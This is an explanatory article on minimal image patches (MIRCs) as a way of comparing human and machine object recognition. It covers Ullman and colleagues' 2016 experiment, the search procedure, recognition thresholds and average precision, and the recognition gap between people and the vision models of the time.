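# Minimal image patches as explanations of object recognition: the method and its limits

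## Recognizing an object from part of an image

People can name an object from a small part of a picture of it. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, measured how small that part can be. They took ten greyscale photographs, each of a different kind of object, cut them down in small steps, and showed the pieces to thousands of people online. In one case, 93% of viewers could name a horse from a small patch of its photograph, but 3% could when the researchers reduced that patch slightly further.

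Shimon Ullman, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, said in a 2015 lecture on the experiment that 30 people saw each patch, so the number who recognized the horse fell from about 28 to one. Nobody saw both patches, because someone who has already found the horse in the better patch will go on finding it in the worse one.

The horse isn't a freak case. A patch of a boat went from 80% to 0%, and the main thing missing from the second version was one sharp corner at the tip. Ullman, in *Minimal Images Class*, a later set of slides, lists two more pairs, which fell from 88% to 14% and from 88% to 16%. Casile, Cordier and colleagues, in *Neural correlates of minimal recognizable configurations in the human brain*, showed some of the same images to 12 epilepsy patients and got an even bigger average drop, 87% against 71% in the 2016 study. (They picked the pairs separately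 for each patient, which makes a big drop easier to get.)

The two horse patches are nearly identical, so whatever the second one lacks must matter a great deal for human recognition. Researchers can then show the same patches to a neural network and check whether it depends on the same information. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, counts this among the most direct comparisons of people and networks yet made. A minimal recognizable configuration, or MIRC, is Ullman and colleagues' term for a patch in which people can only just recognize the object. They called its unrecognizable reduced versions sub-MIRCs. The networks they tested in 2016 did not stop recognizing objects at the same point as people.

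The share of correct answers drops almost all at once, so most people probably rely on much the same features, as Ullman concluded. If each person relied on different features, depending on which horses and ships they had seen, some would stop recognizing the object earlier than others, and the share would fall gradually. In the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Less than Meets the Eye*, Ullman went further and said that "object recognition is hardwired and works the same in all of us". The steep drop doesn't show that recognition is hardwired, because people who have all seen plenty of horses could have learned the same features.

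### From pixels to an answer

Comparing people with a network takes some care, because the two don't answer in the same form.

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image and picks a class for it, such as "horse". The image reaches the program as an array of numbers. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, uses the example of a picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. That makes 3,072 numbers going in. Ten come out, one score for each of ten classes. In the simplest kind of classifier, the score for class $k$ is a weighted sum of the pixel values $x$ plus a constant:

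$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$$

Training adjusts the weights on example images until the right class tends to get the highest score. A deep network has many layers of computation between the pixels and the scores, but it usually still ends with one score per class.

Raw scores have no fixed scale, so most classifiers convert them into probabilities with a function called softmax, which *Classification* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives as

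$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The probability for a class is the classifier's *confidence* in it. If the scores are 3 for horse, 1 for dog and 0 for airplane, the confidences are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If all three scores fell by ten, the confidences would stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The confidence in "horse" can therefore be high even when the image doesn't look much like a horse, as long as horse scores well above the other classes on the list.

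Image classification assumes a fixed set of labels from which the classifier chooses, as Batra states in *CS 4803 / 7643*, a deep-learning course at Georgia Tech. This is a *closed-set* choice, so a standard classifier with ten classes will assign one of the ten even to a patch of bare sky, and random guessing would be right about one time in ten. The people in Ullman's experiment did *open naming*, which meant naming each patch without a list of options. Lucky guesses were therefore rare, and the 3% recognition rate for the reduced horse patch is close to zero.

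### Thresholds and average precision

For people, the *recognition rate* of a patch is the share of viewers who name the object correctly. A model instead gives a patch a score, such as 0.6 for "horse", so the experimenter has to set an *acceptance threshold*, a score above which the response counts as recognition. The model's recognition rate on a set of horse patches is then the share of patches that score above the threshold.

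A model's recognition rate depends heavily on its threshold, the score above which it accepts a patch. Suppose a model scores six patches for "horse", and they show a horse (0.9), a dog (0.8), a horse (0.7), a chair (0.6), a car (0.5) and a horse (0.3). With a threshold of 0.65, the model accepts two of the three horses and wrongly accepts the dog. With a threshold of 0.2, its recognition rate is 100%, but it also accepts the dog, the chair and the car. In the lecture, Ullman made this point about networks that seemed to do well on small patches. He said that even a very bad classifier can reach 80% if the threshold is low enough, so one also has to count the patches it wrongly accepts.

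*Average precision* doesn't require a threshold because it scores the whole ranking. For each horse in the list, it takes the fraction of patches from the top down to and including that one that are horses, then averages these fractions. In the example, the fractions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 0.72. A model that ranked all three horses above everything else would score 1.

Average precision depends on the share of patches that show horses, however. For a long list in random order, it is close to that share, so 0.72 would be barely better than chance if seven patches in ten showed horses, but excellent if only one in a thousand did.

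### How much a patch contains

There are two ways to reduce a patch slightly. *Cropping* cuts a strip off the edge and leaves the rest unchanged. *Lowering the resolution* keeps the whole view but represents it with fewer, coarser points, so fine detail disappears first. In Ullman's lecture example, a patch of 50 by 50 points becomes 48 by 48, either by cropping two rows and two columns or by resampling the whole patch slightly more coarsely. Both methods reduce the number of points from 2,500 to 2,304, about 8%. Cropping can remove the tip of a boat completely, while resampling blurs every edge in the patch a little.

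These points are *image samples*, not screen pixels. Enlarging a tiny picture to fill a monitor makes it cover a million pixels without adding any detail. On the project page for the 2016 study, Ullman and colleagues define the number of image samples as the number needed to represent the image without redundancy, which is twice its highest spatial frequency. If the finest pattern in a patch is 25 light-dark cycles across, the patch is 50 samples wide at any display size. The researchers smoothly enlarged every patch to 100 by 100 pixels before showing it, so viewers didn't have to recognize objects in tiny pictures.

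People can still recognize an object from surprisingly few image samples. Ullman put some recognizable patches at 15 or 20 samples across. He estimated that the fovea, the small area of sharp vision at the center of the retina, takes in about 250 by 250 samples.

Enlarging a patch can reduce how much of the object each part of a network receives. Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional, which means that each unit (one of the small computations that make up a layer) takes input only from a small window of the layer below. The region of the original image that can affect a unit is its *receptive field*. If every window is 3 by 3, a unit in the first layer has a receptive field 3 pixels wide, one in the second layer 5, and one in the third 7. Deep in a network, the fields can in theory cover the whole picture. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding the Effective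 Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the pixels with much influence on a unit occupy only a fraction of its theoretical field, and that the influence fades from the middle outward in a bell curve. If a horse's ear is enlarged to fill the input, a unit that used to receive the whole ear may now receive only a bit of its edge.

### Why whole photographs hide single features

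An obvious alternative to using minimal patches is to cover one feature at a time in a full photograph and see when people stop recognizing the object.

Covering one part of a photograph mostly fails to show whether that part matters, because a photograph contains many patches that are each enough for recognition. The ten images in the 2016 study had an average of 16.9 MIRCs each. In the picture of an eagle, some were coarse versions of nearly the whole bird and others were small areas around the head and eye. If someone covers the eye, viewers can still recognize the eagle from the coarse outline of its body. Repeating the test with the beak and the wing could lead to the false conclusion that no part of the eagle matters. Casile and colleagues note that in everyday vision, too, one object often blocks a large part of another with little effect on recognition.

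A viewer can recognize the whole eagle from any one of seventeen patches, but a single minimal patch has no such backup. The viewer needs all the features left in it, including the curve of the beak and the edge of the eye, because by definition any further small reduction pushes recognition below the cutoff. Losing a feature that wouldn't be missed in the full image can therefore lower the recognition rate from 80% to 0%.

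The same redundancy can hide a model's mistakes. Ullman roughly estimated that each object has 20 minimal patches, and a classifier that gets two of them wrong will still name the object. Two systems could therefore do equally well on whole photographs while relying on different features, so high accuracy on ordinary images is weak evidence that a model sees as people do. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) supports this with a different kind of evidence. It evaluated three leading models that handle both images and text, using 51 tests from clinical and experimental batteries. The models excelled at straightforward object recognition but had widespread deficits in low- and mid-level vision, the more elementary abilities that people acquire without explicit training. These deficits would count as clinically significant in a person.

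### The earlier work on informative fragments

Before minimal patches, researchers had tried other ways to find the features that matter for recognition. In 2001 Gosselin and Schyns introduced Bubbles, a technique in which people view an object through small openings and the experimenter works out which visible areas helped. Ullman, Vidal-Naquet and Sali took a computational approach in *Visual features of intermediate complexity and their use in classification* (2002), asking which pieces of an image would be most useful for telling faces, or cars, from everything else.

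Their program cut more than 10,000 rectangular fragments, of many sizes, out of training images that included 138 faces and 40 cars. It then searched for each fragment in every image of the collection and scored it by how *informative* it was. The word had an exact meaning, the mutual information between the fragment $F$ and the class $C$:

$$I(C,F) = H(C) - H(C \mid F)$$

Here $H(C)$ is the entropy of the class, the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an image contains a face before checking for the fragment. $H(C \mid F)$ is the average uncertainty left after checking. The researchers assumed that 5% of images contain a face, which makes the starting uncertainty about 0.29 bits. Their best face fragment scored 0.20, so checking for that fragment removed roughly 70% of the uncertainty.

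The best fragments were mostly of middling size, with a median of 11% of the object, although this varied a lot. Two things pull against each other. A large piece of one person's face is a near-certain sign of a face, but it hardly ever turns up in a picture of somebody else. A tiny piece turns up in almost every face, and in plenty of rocks and fruit bowls too. Some invented numbers show how this plays out in the formula, again with faces in 5% of images:

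| Fragment | Found in faces | Found in other images | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5% | 0% | 0.01 |
| Medium | 70% | 1% | 0.14 |
| Small | 95% | 40% | 0.05 |

The real classifiers behaved accordingly. Each added up the evidence from the fragments it found in a new image and called the image a face if the total passed a threshold. Intermediate fragments detected 95.6% of faces and raised no false alarms. Fragments about a third of that size detected 97% of faces but gave false alarms on 30.4% of images without faces. Large fragments, at 33% of the face area, raised no false alarms but detected only 39% of faces. Face fragments were also most informative at an intermediate resolution, while the best car fragments were quite coarse. A year later, Vidal-Naquet and Ullman (2003) found in *Object Recognition with Informative Features and Linear Classification* that even a simple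 linear rule classifies efficiently with features this informative.

Mutual information measures how useful a fragment is for classifying a collection of images, and a fragment can score highly even if no person or network uses it. The 2002 study argued that the visual system probably favors informative fragments because classification is so basic to vision, and suggested comparing them with what cells in the visual cortex respond to. In the 2016 experiment, researchers tested people directly, counting the viewers who could name the object from a patch rather than the images in which a fragment appeared.

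## Minimal recognizable configurations: the definition and the search

Researchers can't show people every possible patch of a photograph. A grid of 50 by 50 points contains 42,925 square regions, so showing each one to 30 viewers would require about 1.3 million answers for a single picture. Ullman and colleagues instead covered ten pictures with 3,553 patches. They tried only a few fixed ways of reducing each patch, and they skipped patches that seemed bound to fail. These shortcuts partly determine which patches count as minimal.

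A patch is a MIRC if at least half of its viewers name the object, but fewer than half name it from any of the patch's five *descendants*, which are slightly smaller or coarser versions of it. If $r(p)$ is the recognition rate of patch $p$, and $d_1, \dots, d_5$ are its descendants, the two conditions are

$$r(p) \ge 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad r(d_i) < 0.5 \ \text{ for every } i$$

The definition doesn't limit what the patch shows. In the lecture *Atoms of Recognition*, Ullman explained that the team chose the word "configuration" because these patches aren't whole objects and needn't be well-delineated parts such as an eye or a wheel.

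A MIRC also depends on the observer. Funke and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, stress that the definition can apply to a group of people or to an algorithm, and that each can have its own MIRCs in the same photograph. The 2016 search covered only human MIRCs.

### Five descendants at a time

The ten photographs showed a fly, a ship, an eagle, a pair of glasses, a bike, a suit, a plane, a horse, a car and an eye. Each began at 50 by 50 image samples. When viewers recognized a patch, the researchers made five descendants from it. Four were crops that kept 80% of its width and height, each anchored at a different corner. The fifth was the whole patch at 80% of the resolution.

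A 50-sample photograph therefore had five descendants, all 40 samples across. New viewers tried to name the object in each of these, and every descendant that at least half of them recognized got five descendants of its own. The widths along any branch of this tree are

$$50 \to 40 \to 32 \to 25.6 \to 20.5 \to 16.4 \to 13.1$$

A patch's width in samples shows how many steps it is from the original, but not whether those steps were crops or cuts in resolution. Five crops leave a third of the photograph's width in full detail, and five cuts in resolution leave the whole photograph at a third of its original resolution, but both patches are 16.4 samples across. Most branches mix the two, which is how the eagle could yield both a coarse outline of nearly the whole bird and a small area around its eye.

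Each crop that turns a MIRC into a descendant keeps only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the area, so it removes more than a third of the patch. The cut in resolution removes the same share of the samples, far more than the 8% in Ullman's lecture example. Ullman and colleagues call the change "minute" despite these losses, and the horse patches do look alike side by side.

The word fits better when the change is compared with the original photograph. Five crops leave about 11% of the photograph's area, and a sixth removes another 4%. A viewer who could see the whole horse would not miss that 4%, but it is more than a third of what remains after five crops, so we should expect some fall in recognition.

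### Which patches the researchers could skip

Six steps down the tree, there are $5^6$ = 15,625 routes from each photograph. Many of them end at practically the same patch, because the order of cropping a corner and lowering the resolution barely matters, but thousands of different patches remain.

Ullman and colleagues cut this number with the *monotonicity assumption*, that adding image content never turns a recognized patch into an unrecognized one. Under this assumption, a patch that viewers fail to recognize has no recognizable smaller crops or coarser copies, so the researchers could end a branch at the first failure.

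The assumption can also rule out patches on other branches. In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on 36 short first-person videos of kitchen tasks. They dropped any crop that lay completely inside one that viewers had already failed to recognize, whichever branch it came from. When several crops overlapped by at least 95%, they tested one and assumed the others would be recognized equally well. They also capped the number of crops tested per video, so they may have missed some MIRCs.

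For people, monotonicity is a reasonable assumption, because seeing more of an object usually helps. It isn't guaranteed. A patch might show part of a moth's wing that people can recognize, while a slightly larger one includes so much bark that they take the whole thing for a tree. The search would then stop at the larger patch and never reach the recognizable one inside it. (Image classifiers do break the assumption, which matters more when researchers run the search on a network.)

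Testing only corner crops can also miss a smaller recognizable crop, even if monotonicity holds. A patch 50 samples wide has four corner crops, each 40 by 40. A 40 by 40 crop from the middle, which trims five samples from every side, doesn't fit inside any of them. Viewers could fail on all five descendants and still recognize the object from this middle crop, especially if the object sits in the center with empty margins. The patch would then count as a MIRC even though people could recognize a smaller version.

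Funke and colleagues searched for a network's MIRCs first with only the four corner crops, as in the human experiment, and then with crops at every position, one pixel apart. The MIRCs were smaller when every position was allowed.

They also used a *greedy* search, following only the highest-scoring descendant at each step, which yields at most one MIRC per photograph. Ullman and colleagues followed every descendant that people recognized, so they could find many.

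Researchers can avoid most of these shortcuts when they test a network. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) ran a classifier on every square region of several fixed sizes, which took about five minutes per image on eight graphics processors. They note that doing the same with people would take prohibitively long.

### Fourteen thousand viewers

Ullman and colleagues recruited 14,008 people for the 2016 experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw at most one patch from each photograph and couldn't take part again. With about 30 viewers per patch, each person saw seven or eight patches on average.

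The researchers needed so many people because seeing a better patch first helps a person recognize a worse one. A later experiment suggests how large this effect can be. In *Primed for Action*, Rybansky, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) showed 36 people a still frame from a video for 400 milliseconds before they watched the video itself. For minimal videos, people named the action correctly 78% of the time after the normal still, but 57% of the time after a scrambled version of it. That difference of 21 percentage points is easily enough to move a patch across a 50% criterion.

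Viewers in the 2016 experiment could look for as long as they liked, and they typed their answers. The researchers accepted answers that were closely enough related to the right one in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and links each to broader and narrower terms. For the horse, they accepted "cow" because both animals come under "hoofed mammal" in WordNet.

People paid to do small tasks online may not be attentive, so the researchers mixed in *catch images*, easy pictures that anyone who was trying should get right. To check the results, they split the viewers into two halves and found a correlation of 0.91 between the halves' recognition rates. They also repeated part of the experiment in a laboratory, and those rates had a correlation of 0.84 with the online ones.

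These correlations show that the rates are reliable overall and that the online setting didn't distort them much. They are weaker evidence about patches near the criterion. The patches ranged from very easy to nearly impossible to recognize, and over such a wide range, two sets of rates can correlate strongly even if each rate is off by several points. With 30 viewers, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine points. If 55% of all people would recognize a patch, there is nearly a one-in-four chance that fewer than half of its 30 viewers will. Some patches are probably in the catalog, and others missing from it, by chance.

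### How many MIRCs, and how sharp a drop

Ullman and colleagues found an average of 15.1 MIRCs per photograph (standard deviation 7.6) after excluding those that overlapped heavily with others. The higher average of 16.9 probably includes the overlapping ones. The mean width was 14.92 samples (standard deviation 5.2), so a typical MIRC is five or six steps down the tree and has about a tenth as many samples as the original photograph.

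To measure how sharply recognition fell, they defined the *recognition gradient* of a MIRC as the largest drop in recognition rate from the MIRC to any of its five descendants:

$$g(p) = r(p) - \min_i r(d_i)$$

If 80% of viewers recognize a MIRC, and 45%, 40%, 30%, 25% and 10% recognize its five descendants, the gradient is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The mean gradient was 0.57 ± 0.11.

The definition of a MIRC doesn't require a drop anywhere near this large. A patch with a 51% recognition rate would qualify if its descendants all had rates of 49%, a gradient of 0.02. If recognition fell evenly from 100% to 0% over the six steps from 50 samples to 13.1, each step would lower it by about 17 percentage points. The measured drop was more than three times that.

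However, part of the 0.57 gradient comes from how the researchers calculated it. They used the lowest of five recognition rates, each measured in a small group of viewers. If 30% of all people would recognize each of the five descendants, the lowest measured rate would average only about 20% by chance, which would add 0.1 to the gradient. Even after subtracting this 0.1, the drop is far steeper than an even decline.

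The average drop of 71% that Casile and colleagues used for comparison covers only MIRCs with a recognition rate above 65% and sub-MIRCs with a rate below 20%, according to Funke and colleagues, who asked the original team. Choosing pairs this way guarantees a drop of at least 45 percentage points. The gradient of 0.57 has no guaranteed minimum, so it is better evidence that human recognition falls sharply. Ullman and colleagues used the selected pairs to compare people with computer models, which showed a much smaller drop.

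### Minimal, smallest and most informative

A MIRC is *locally minimal*, which means people can't recognize its reduced versions. They may still recognize much smaller patches elsewhere in the photograph. A MIRC also isn't necessarily the patch that gives the best evidence of what the object is.

In *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020) define the *minimal recognizable patch* as the smallest patch in the whole image from which a neural network gets the class right. If several patches of that size work, they take the one with the highest score, so each image has just one. They distinguish this patch from locally minimal patches, which they call computational MIRCs. An image can have dozens of these in many sizes, and the minimal recognizable patch is usually one of them.

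An invented example shows how the ideas come apart. Suppose that people see three patches of a photograph of a car:

| Patch | Samples across | Recognition rate | Rate of its best descendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and bumper | 20.5 | 70% | 30% |
| Roof and windows | 20.5 | 90% | 65% |
| Headlight | 13.1 | 55% | 10% |

The wheel and bumper form a MIRC, because people can't recognize any reduced version of that patch. The headlight is also a MIRC, and it is the smallest recognizable patch of the three. The roof and windows give viewers more information than any other patch of that size, but they aren't a MIRC, because most people can still recognize a reduced version.

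The most informative patch of a given size often contains more than recognition requires, so it isn't minimal. A MIRC is useful because researchers can compare it with its sub-MIRCs to see which piece mattered. The smallest recognizable patch shows how little of the image is enough, but it doesn't reveal the other dozen or more patches that would also be enough.

### The criterion and the size of the step

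The 50% criterion is arbitrary, but Ullman and colleagues report that the results hardly depend on it, because recognition drops so sharply. If a patch has a rate of 90% and its descendants are all under 20%, it is a MIRC at any criterion between those values. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum also got similar results when they set their network's criterion from 0.2 to 0.7. The choice matters only for patches with smaller drops. In the kitchen study, for example, 65% of viewers recognized one MIRC taken from a video of someone closing something, so it would have failed a 70% criterion.

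The step size matters more, because with 20% steps a patch counts as minimal even if it could have lost 10% and still been recognized. A MIRC that is 16.4 samples across might be recognizable down to just over 13.1 samples, so the mean width of 14.92 samples is probably larger than people need.

With a large step, researchers also can't see how recognition drops. It might drop suddenly when the tip of the boat disappears, or steadily as the crop moves inward. An experiment that measures only the two ends would find the same gradient either way. A corner crop trims two sides at once, so one way to find out more, which Ullman described, is to trim only the left side or only the bottom and see which matters.

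Later studies have used different steps. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, made larger crops and left out the change in resolution. Srivastava and colleagues trimmed a fixed two pixels, as did Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, which removes a much larger fraction of a small patch than of a large one.

| Study | Observer | Reductions tested | Area that a crop keeps |
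|---|---|---|---|
| Ullman and colleagues | People | Four corner crops, one coarser copy | 64% |
| Farahat and colleagues | Networks | Four crops | 56% |
| Fonaryov and Lindenbaum | Network | Nine crops | 88% of a 32-pixel patch, 69% of a 12-pixel patch |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Networks | Crops two pixels narrower | 96% of a 100-pixel patch |

A drop of 0.5 is therefore much more surprising in a study whose steps remove 4% of the area than in one whose steps remove 44%.

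Small steps also produce many near-duplicates. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum found 51.5 computational MIRCs per image, compared with 15.1 for people. When they stopped counting patches that differed only by a shift of one pixel, the number fell to 20.6. The count depends heavily on how much overlap the researchers allow, so it is a poor measure of how many separate clues an image contains.

The definition also depends on how many of the reduced versions have to fail. Ullman and colleagues required all of them to fail, which Srivastava and colleagues call a *strict* rule. Under a *loose* rule, one failure is enough. A large, clear patch would then qualify if one corner crop cut off the horse's head, even if viewers had no trouble with the other four. For one network and one size of region, Srivastava and colleagues found that the loose rule picked out about 20 times as many regions as the strict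 one.

### What counts as a correct answer

A lenient scoring rule makes MIRCs smaller. If "cow" counts as correct for a horse, a patch can pass when viewers can tell only that it shows a large hoofed animal. If only "horse" counts, the search stops earlier, at a patch that still contains whatever distinguishes a horse from a cow.

The right answer is harder to determine for actions. In *Seeing Just Enough*, which describes the human part of the kitchen study, Rybansky, Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues (2026) found mistakes in the labels that came with the videos. One video of a person washing a bowl was labeled "turn-off tap". So they asked 136 people to describe the full videos and based new labels on what most of them wrote. Another 4,360 people then took part in the search, which found 474 MIRCs.

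These viewers typed up to three words, such as "wash bowl", and a program compared each answer with the label. It used language models that turn words into lists of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. The score was

$$S = C - (C_O \cdot p)^2 + (C_A \cdot b)^2$$

where $C$ is the similarity between the whole answer and the label, $C_O$ is the similarity between the two objects, and $C_A$ is the similarity between the two actions. The constants $p$ and $b$ set the size of a penalty and a bonus. Without them, "hold bowl" might pass for "wash bowl" simply because both mention a bowl. The formula gives more weight to the verb. The researchers chose the passing score so that the program's decisions matched those of people who had marked answers by hand.

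The result also depends on the question viewers have to answer. *A model for interpreting social interactions in local image regions* (2017) describes the same kind of search with pictures of people interacting, where viewers had to recognize the type of interaction. A patch that clearly showed two people would fail if viewers couldn't tell what the people were doing together. The search usually found several minimal patches in each picture, showing different parts of the body.

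A network's list of possible answers has a similar effect. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum's network had only ten classes to choose from, and they think this is why many of its minimal patches were too small for people to recognize. A bit of curved edge may be enough to choose "automobile" over nine alternatives, but a person who could name any object needs to see more of the image.

Viewing time also affects recognition. Benoni and Harari (2020), in *What Takes the Brain so Long*, showed people MIRCs for between 200 milliseconds and two seconds, or for as long as they wanted. In some conditions, a second image (a *mask*) followed immediately to interrupt processing of the first. With a mask, recognition improved gradually with longer viewing. Even with unlimited time, people recognized MIRCs only about as often as they recognized whole objects shown for 50 milliseconds before a mask. If Ullman and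 colleagues had shown each patch for a fifth of a second and then a mask, fewer patches would have reached 50% recognition, and the search would have ended with larger MIRCs.

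## The recognition gap and the 2016 comparison with computer models

People usually recognize a MIRC and fail on its sub-MIRC. Ullman and colleagues gave these patches to several leading computer models of the time to find out whether they fail at the same point. They compared the results using the *recognition gap*, the recognition rate for a group of MIRCs minus the rate for their sub-MIRCs. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the models.

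The researchers concluded that people use features and processes that the models lacked. The data show that the models responded to these patches differently from people. It is harder to show that the models were missing something they needed, partly because the researchers had chosen the patches by how well people did on them.

### Matching the model's threshold to people

A badly chosen acceptance threshold could make any model look unlike people. The recognition gap is zero if the threshold is so low that the model accepts every MIRC and sub-MIRC, or so high that it accepts none.

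Ullman and colleagues dealt with this by matching each model to people on the MIRCs. For each class, they set the threshold so that the model accepted about the same share of MIRCs as people recognized, and then counted how many sub-MIRCs also passed. If $M$ is the set of MIRCs, $U$ the set of sub-MIRCs, $s$ the model's score and $t$ the threshold, the gap is

$$G = \frac{|\{m \in M : s(m) \ge t\}|}{|M|} - \frac{|\{u \in U : s(u) \ge t\}|}{|U|}$$

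where $t$ makes the first fraction as close as possible to the human rate.

For example, people recognized the MIRCs from the photograph of an eye 81% of the time on average. The researchers therefore set the model's threshold so that it accepted 12 of the 15 MIRCs, or 80%. At that threshold the model also accepted 65% of the sub-MIRCs, so its recognition gap was about 0.15. People recognized each of the sub-MIRCs less than 20% of the time, so the human gap was more than 0.6.

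With a gap this small, the model's scores for MIRCs and sub-MIRCs must overlap heavily. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, recognition rates of 80% and 65% put the centers of the curves just under half a standard deviation apart. To match the average human gap, the rate would have to fall from 80% to 9%, which would put the centers more than two standard deviations apart.

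A model either accepts or rejects each patch, so with 15 patches, a different result on one changes the model's recognition rate by nearly seven percentage points. The recognition gap for any single class is therefore a rough estimate.

Ullman and colleagues also report that the gap changed little when they set the threshold to accept anywhere from 50% to 90% of the MIRCs.

### The models

The models came from several different traditions in computer vision:

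| Model | How it recognizes an object |
|---|---|
| HMAX | Imitates stages of the visual cortex by matching small templates and keeping the strongest match in each neighborhood |
| HOG with SVM | Counts the edge directions in each small cell of the image (a histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG) and combines the counts with learned weights (a support vector machine, or SVM) |
| Deformable part model | Matches one template for the whole object and others for its parts, which can shift a little at a cost |
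| Bag of words | Lists the small local patterns in the image, mostly ignoring where they are |
| R-CNN | Proposes regions that might contain an object and runs a deep convolutional network on each |

In the slides for the 2015 lecture, Ullman and colleagues describe the models as consistent winners of the standard recognition competitions. That description fits R-CNN best. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) reported that R-CNN reached a mean average precision of 53.3% on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard test of finding objects in photographs, and that this was a relative improvement of more than 30% on the previous best result. HMAX was included because it models the brain. Funke and colleagues point out that models of its kind never came close to human performance on real-world tasks, so its difficulty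 with tiny patches is not very surprising.

All of these models are now outdated. Abbas, Perin and colleagues (2024) used later families, such as EfficientNet, ViT and ConvNeXt, when they compared people with the best networks on objects in unusual poses. The design of the 2016 experiment has lasted better than the models. In 2026, Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues used human-selected patches to test a recent video model, Side4Video.

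### Results after training on whole objects

Ullman and colleagues first trained the models on pictures of whole objects. For each class they used 60 pictures of the object, similar in shape and viewing direction to the photograph in the human experiment, and an average of about 727,000 pictures of other things. The models then did well on new pictures of whole objects, with an average precision of 0.84.

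The researchers then tested the models on an average of about ten MIRCs and 16 sub-MIRCs per class, mixed with 246,000 patches that didn't show the object. Each patch kept its original position and size in the picture, and the rest was plain grey. Average precision fell to 0.07 on the MIRCs and 0.02 on the sub-MIRCs.

An average precision of 0.07 is very low. As a rough guide, 13 of every 14 patches the detector accepts will be wrong. The score is still much better than chance, since a random ordering of ten MIRCs among 246,000 other patches would score below 0.001. Some of the fall from 0.84 to 0.07 may have occurred because the share of pictures showing the object differed between the two tests.

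The recognition gap averaged 0.14 ± 0.24 for the computer-vision models and 0.71 ± 0.05 for people. HMAX had a slightly larger gap than the other models, 0.21. The models' standard deviation is larger than their average, so in some classes a model probably accepted sub-MIRCs at least as often as MIRCs. The human figure varies much less, partly because the researchers kept only pairs with a large drop in human recognition.

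The low precision makes the small gap less informative than it looks. If a model can hardly recognize MIRCs, reducing them further cannot lower its recognition much. Its scores for MIRCs and sub-MIRCs will both be mostly noise, and similar shares of each will pass the threshold. In that case, the gap of 0.14 adds nothing to the finding that these models were bad at recognizing small patches. Ullman said in the lecture that even deep networks could not deal well with minimal images.

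### Results after training on patches

A model that has learned to recognize MIRCs is a better test, so the researchers retrained the models on patches. They cut these from other pictures of the same kind of object, taking the region that corresponded to each MIRC. If the MIRC showed a horse's head and neck, for example, the training patches would show the heads and necks of other horses. According to the lecture slides, each MIRC and sub-MIRC had 30 of these patches, called "siblings". People could recognize them about as well as the originals. In one example, 79% of viewers recognized a sibling of the MIRC and 6% recognized a sibling of the sub-MIRC.

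After this training, the models' average precision on MIRCs rose from 0.07 to 0.74, but the gap rose only from 0.14 to 0.20.

| | Trained on whole objects | Trained on patches |
|---|---|---|
| Models' average precision on MIRCs | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| Models' recognition gap | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Human recognition gap | 0.71 | 0.71 |

This is the strongest result in the comparison. The models could now recognize many of the MIRCs, so poor recognition no longer explains their small gap. They used information that remained when a MIRC was reduced to a sub-MIRC, whereas people relied on information that the reduction removed.

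The recognition gap measures how closely a model resembles people, so a small gap isn't in itself a mistake. A sub-MIRC of a horse still shows part of a horse, so a model that labels it a horse is right. A perfect classifier would recognize every MIRC and every sub-MIRC and would have no gap. The researchers therefore needed other evidence to show that people were better at the task.

That evidence came from false detections, in which a model accepts a patch of something else as the object. The slides give the models' accuracy as 60% when they found 75% of the minimal patches. Given 100 minimal patches, such a model would find 75 and also accept about 50 patches of other things. People made fewer false detections, and on different patches. At least some of what the models relied on was therefore also present in pictures of other things, so they weren't accepting sub-MIRCs by finding better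 evidence than people had.

Ullman and colleagues tested two other explanations for the difference between people and models. The first was that each model only had to decide whether a patch showed one particular object, while people had to pick from everything they could name. When the researchers had the models choose among several classes, the models' gap was similar or slightly smaller. The second was that a deep network might detect the important features in its middle layers and lose them before the final output. When the researchers used the middle layers' responses instead, even the best layers gave results similar to the normal output.

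### From a small gap to missing features

The argument that computer models lack features people use starts from the human results. A slight reduction of a MIRC makes most viewers fail to recognize the object, so it must remove something they needed. This inference is sound, but one reduction can remove several features at once, and the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

The same reduction barely changes the models' scores. Whatever people needed from those patches must therefore have had little influence on the models, at least those trained on patches.

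Ullman and colleagues went further and concluded that the models didn't have these features. But a feature's small influence on the score doesn't prove that it is absent. A network could respond to the sharp tip of a boat in some layer and give it almost no weight, because the hull and the water were enough in its training pictures. The check on the middle layers makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the information might be spread over many units in a way that a classifier can't learn from a few dozen training patches.

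Ullman and colleagues also concluded that the models' way of learning was inadequate, because the models hadn't learned to recognize minimal images as people do, whether they were trained on whole objects or on patches. They accepted that larger models and more training pictures might be enough, but thought this unlikely. Doubling the number of layers hadn't helped, nor had raising the number of training pictures of an object from 60 to 472. Two of the networks had already learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories, and they did about as badly as the other models.

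These checks cover a narrow range. Doubling the depth once doesn't show what several more doublings would do, and a few hundred pictures of a horse is little compared with what a person has seen. The researchers had good grounds for saying that the models of 2016 had not learned to recognize minimal images, but much less evidence about larger networks of the same general type.

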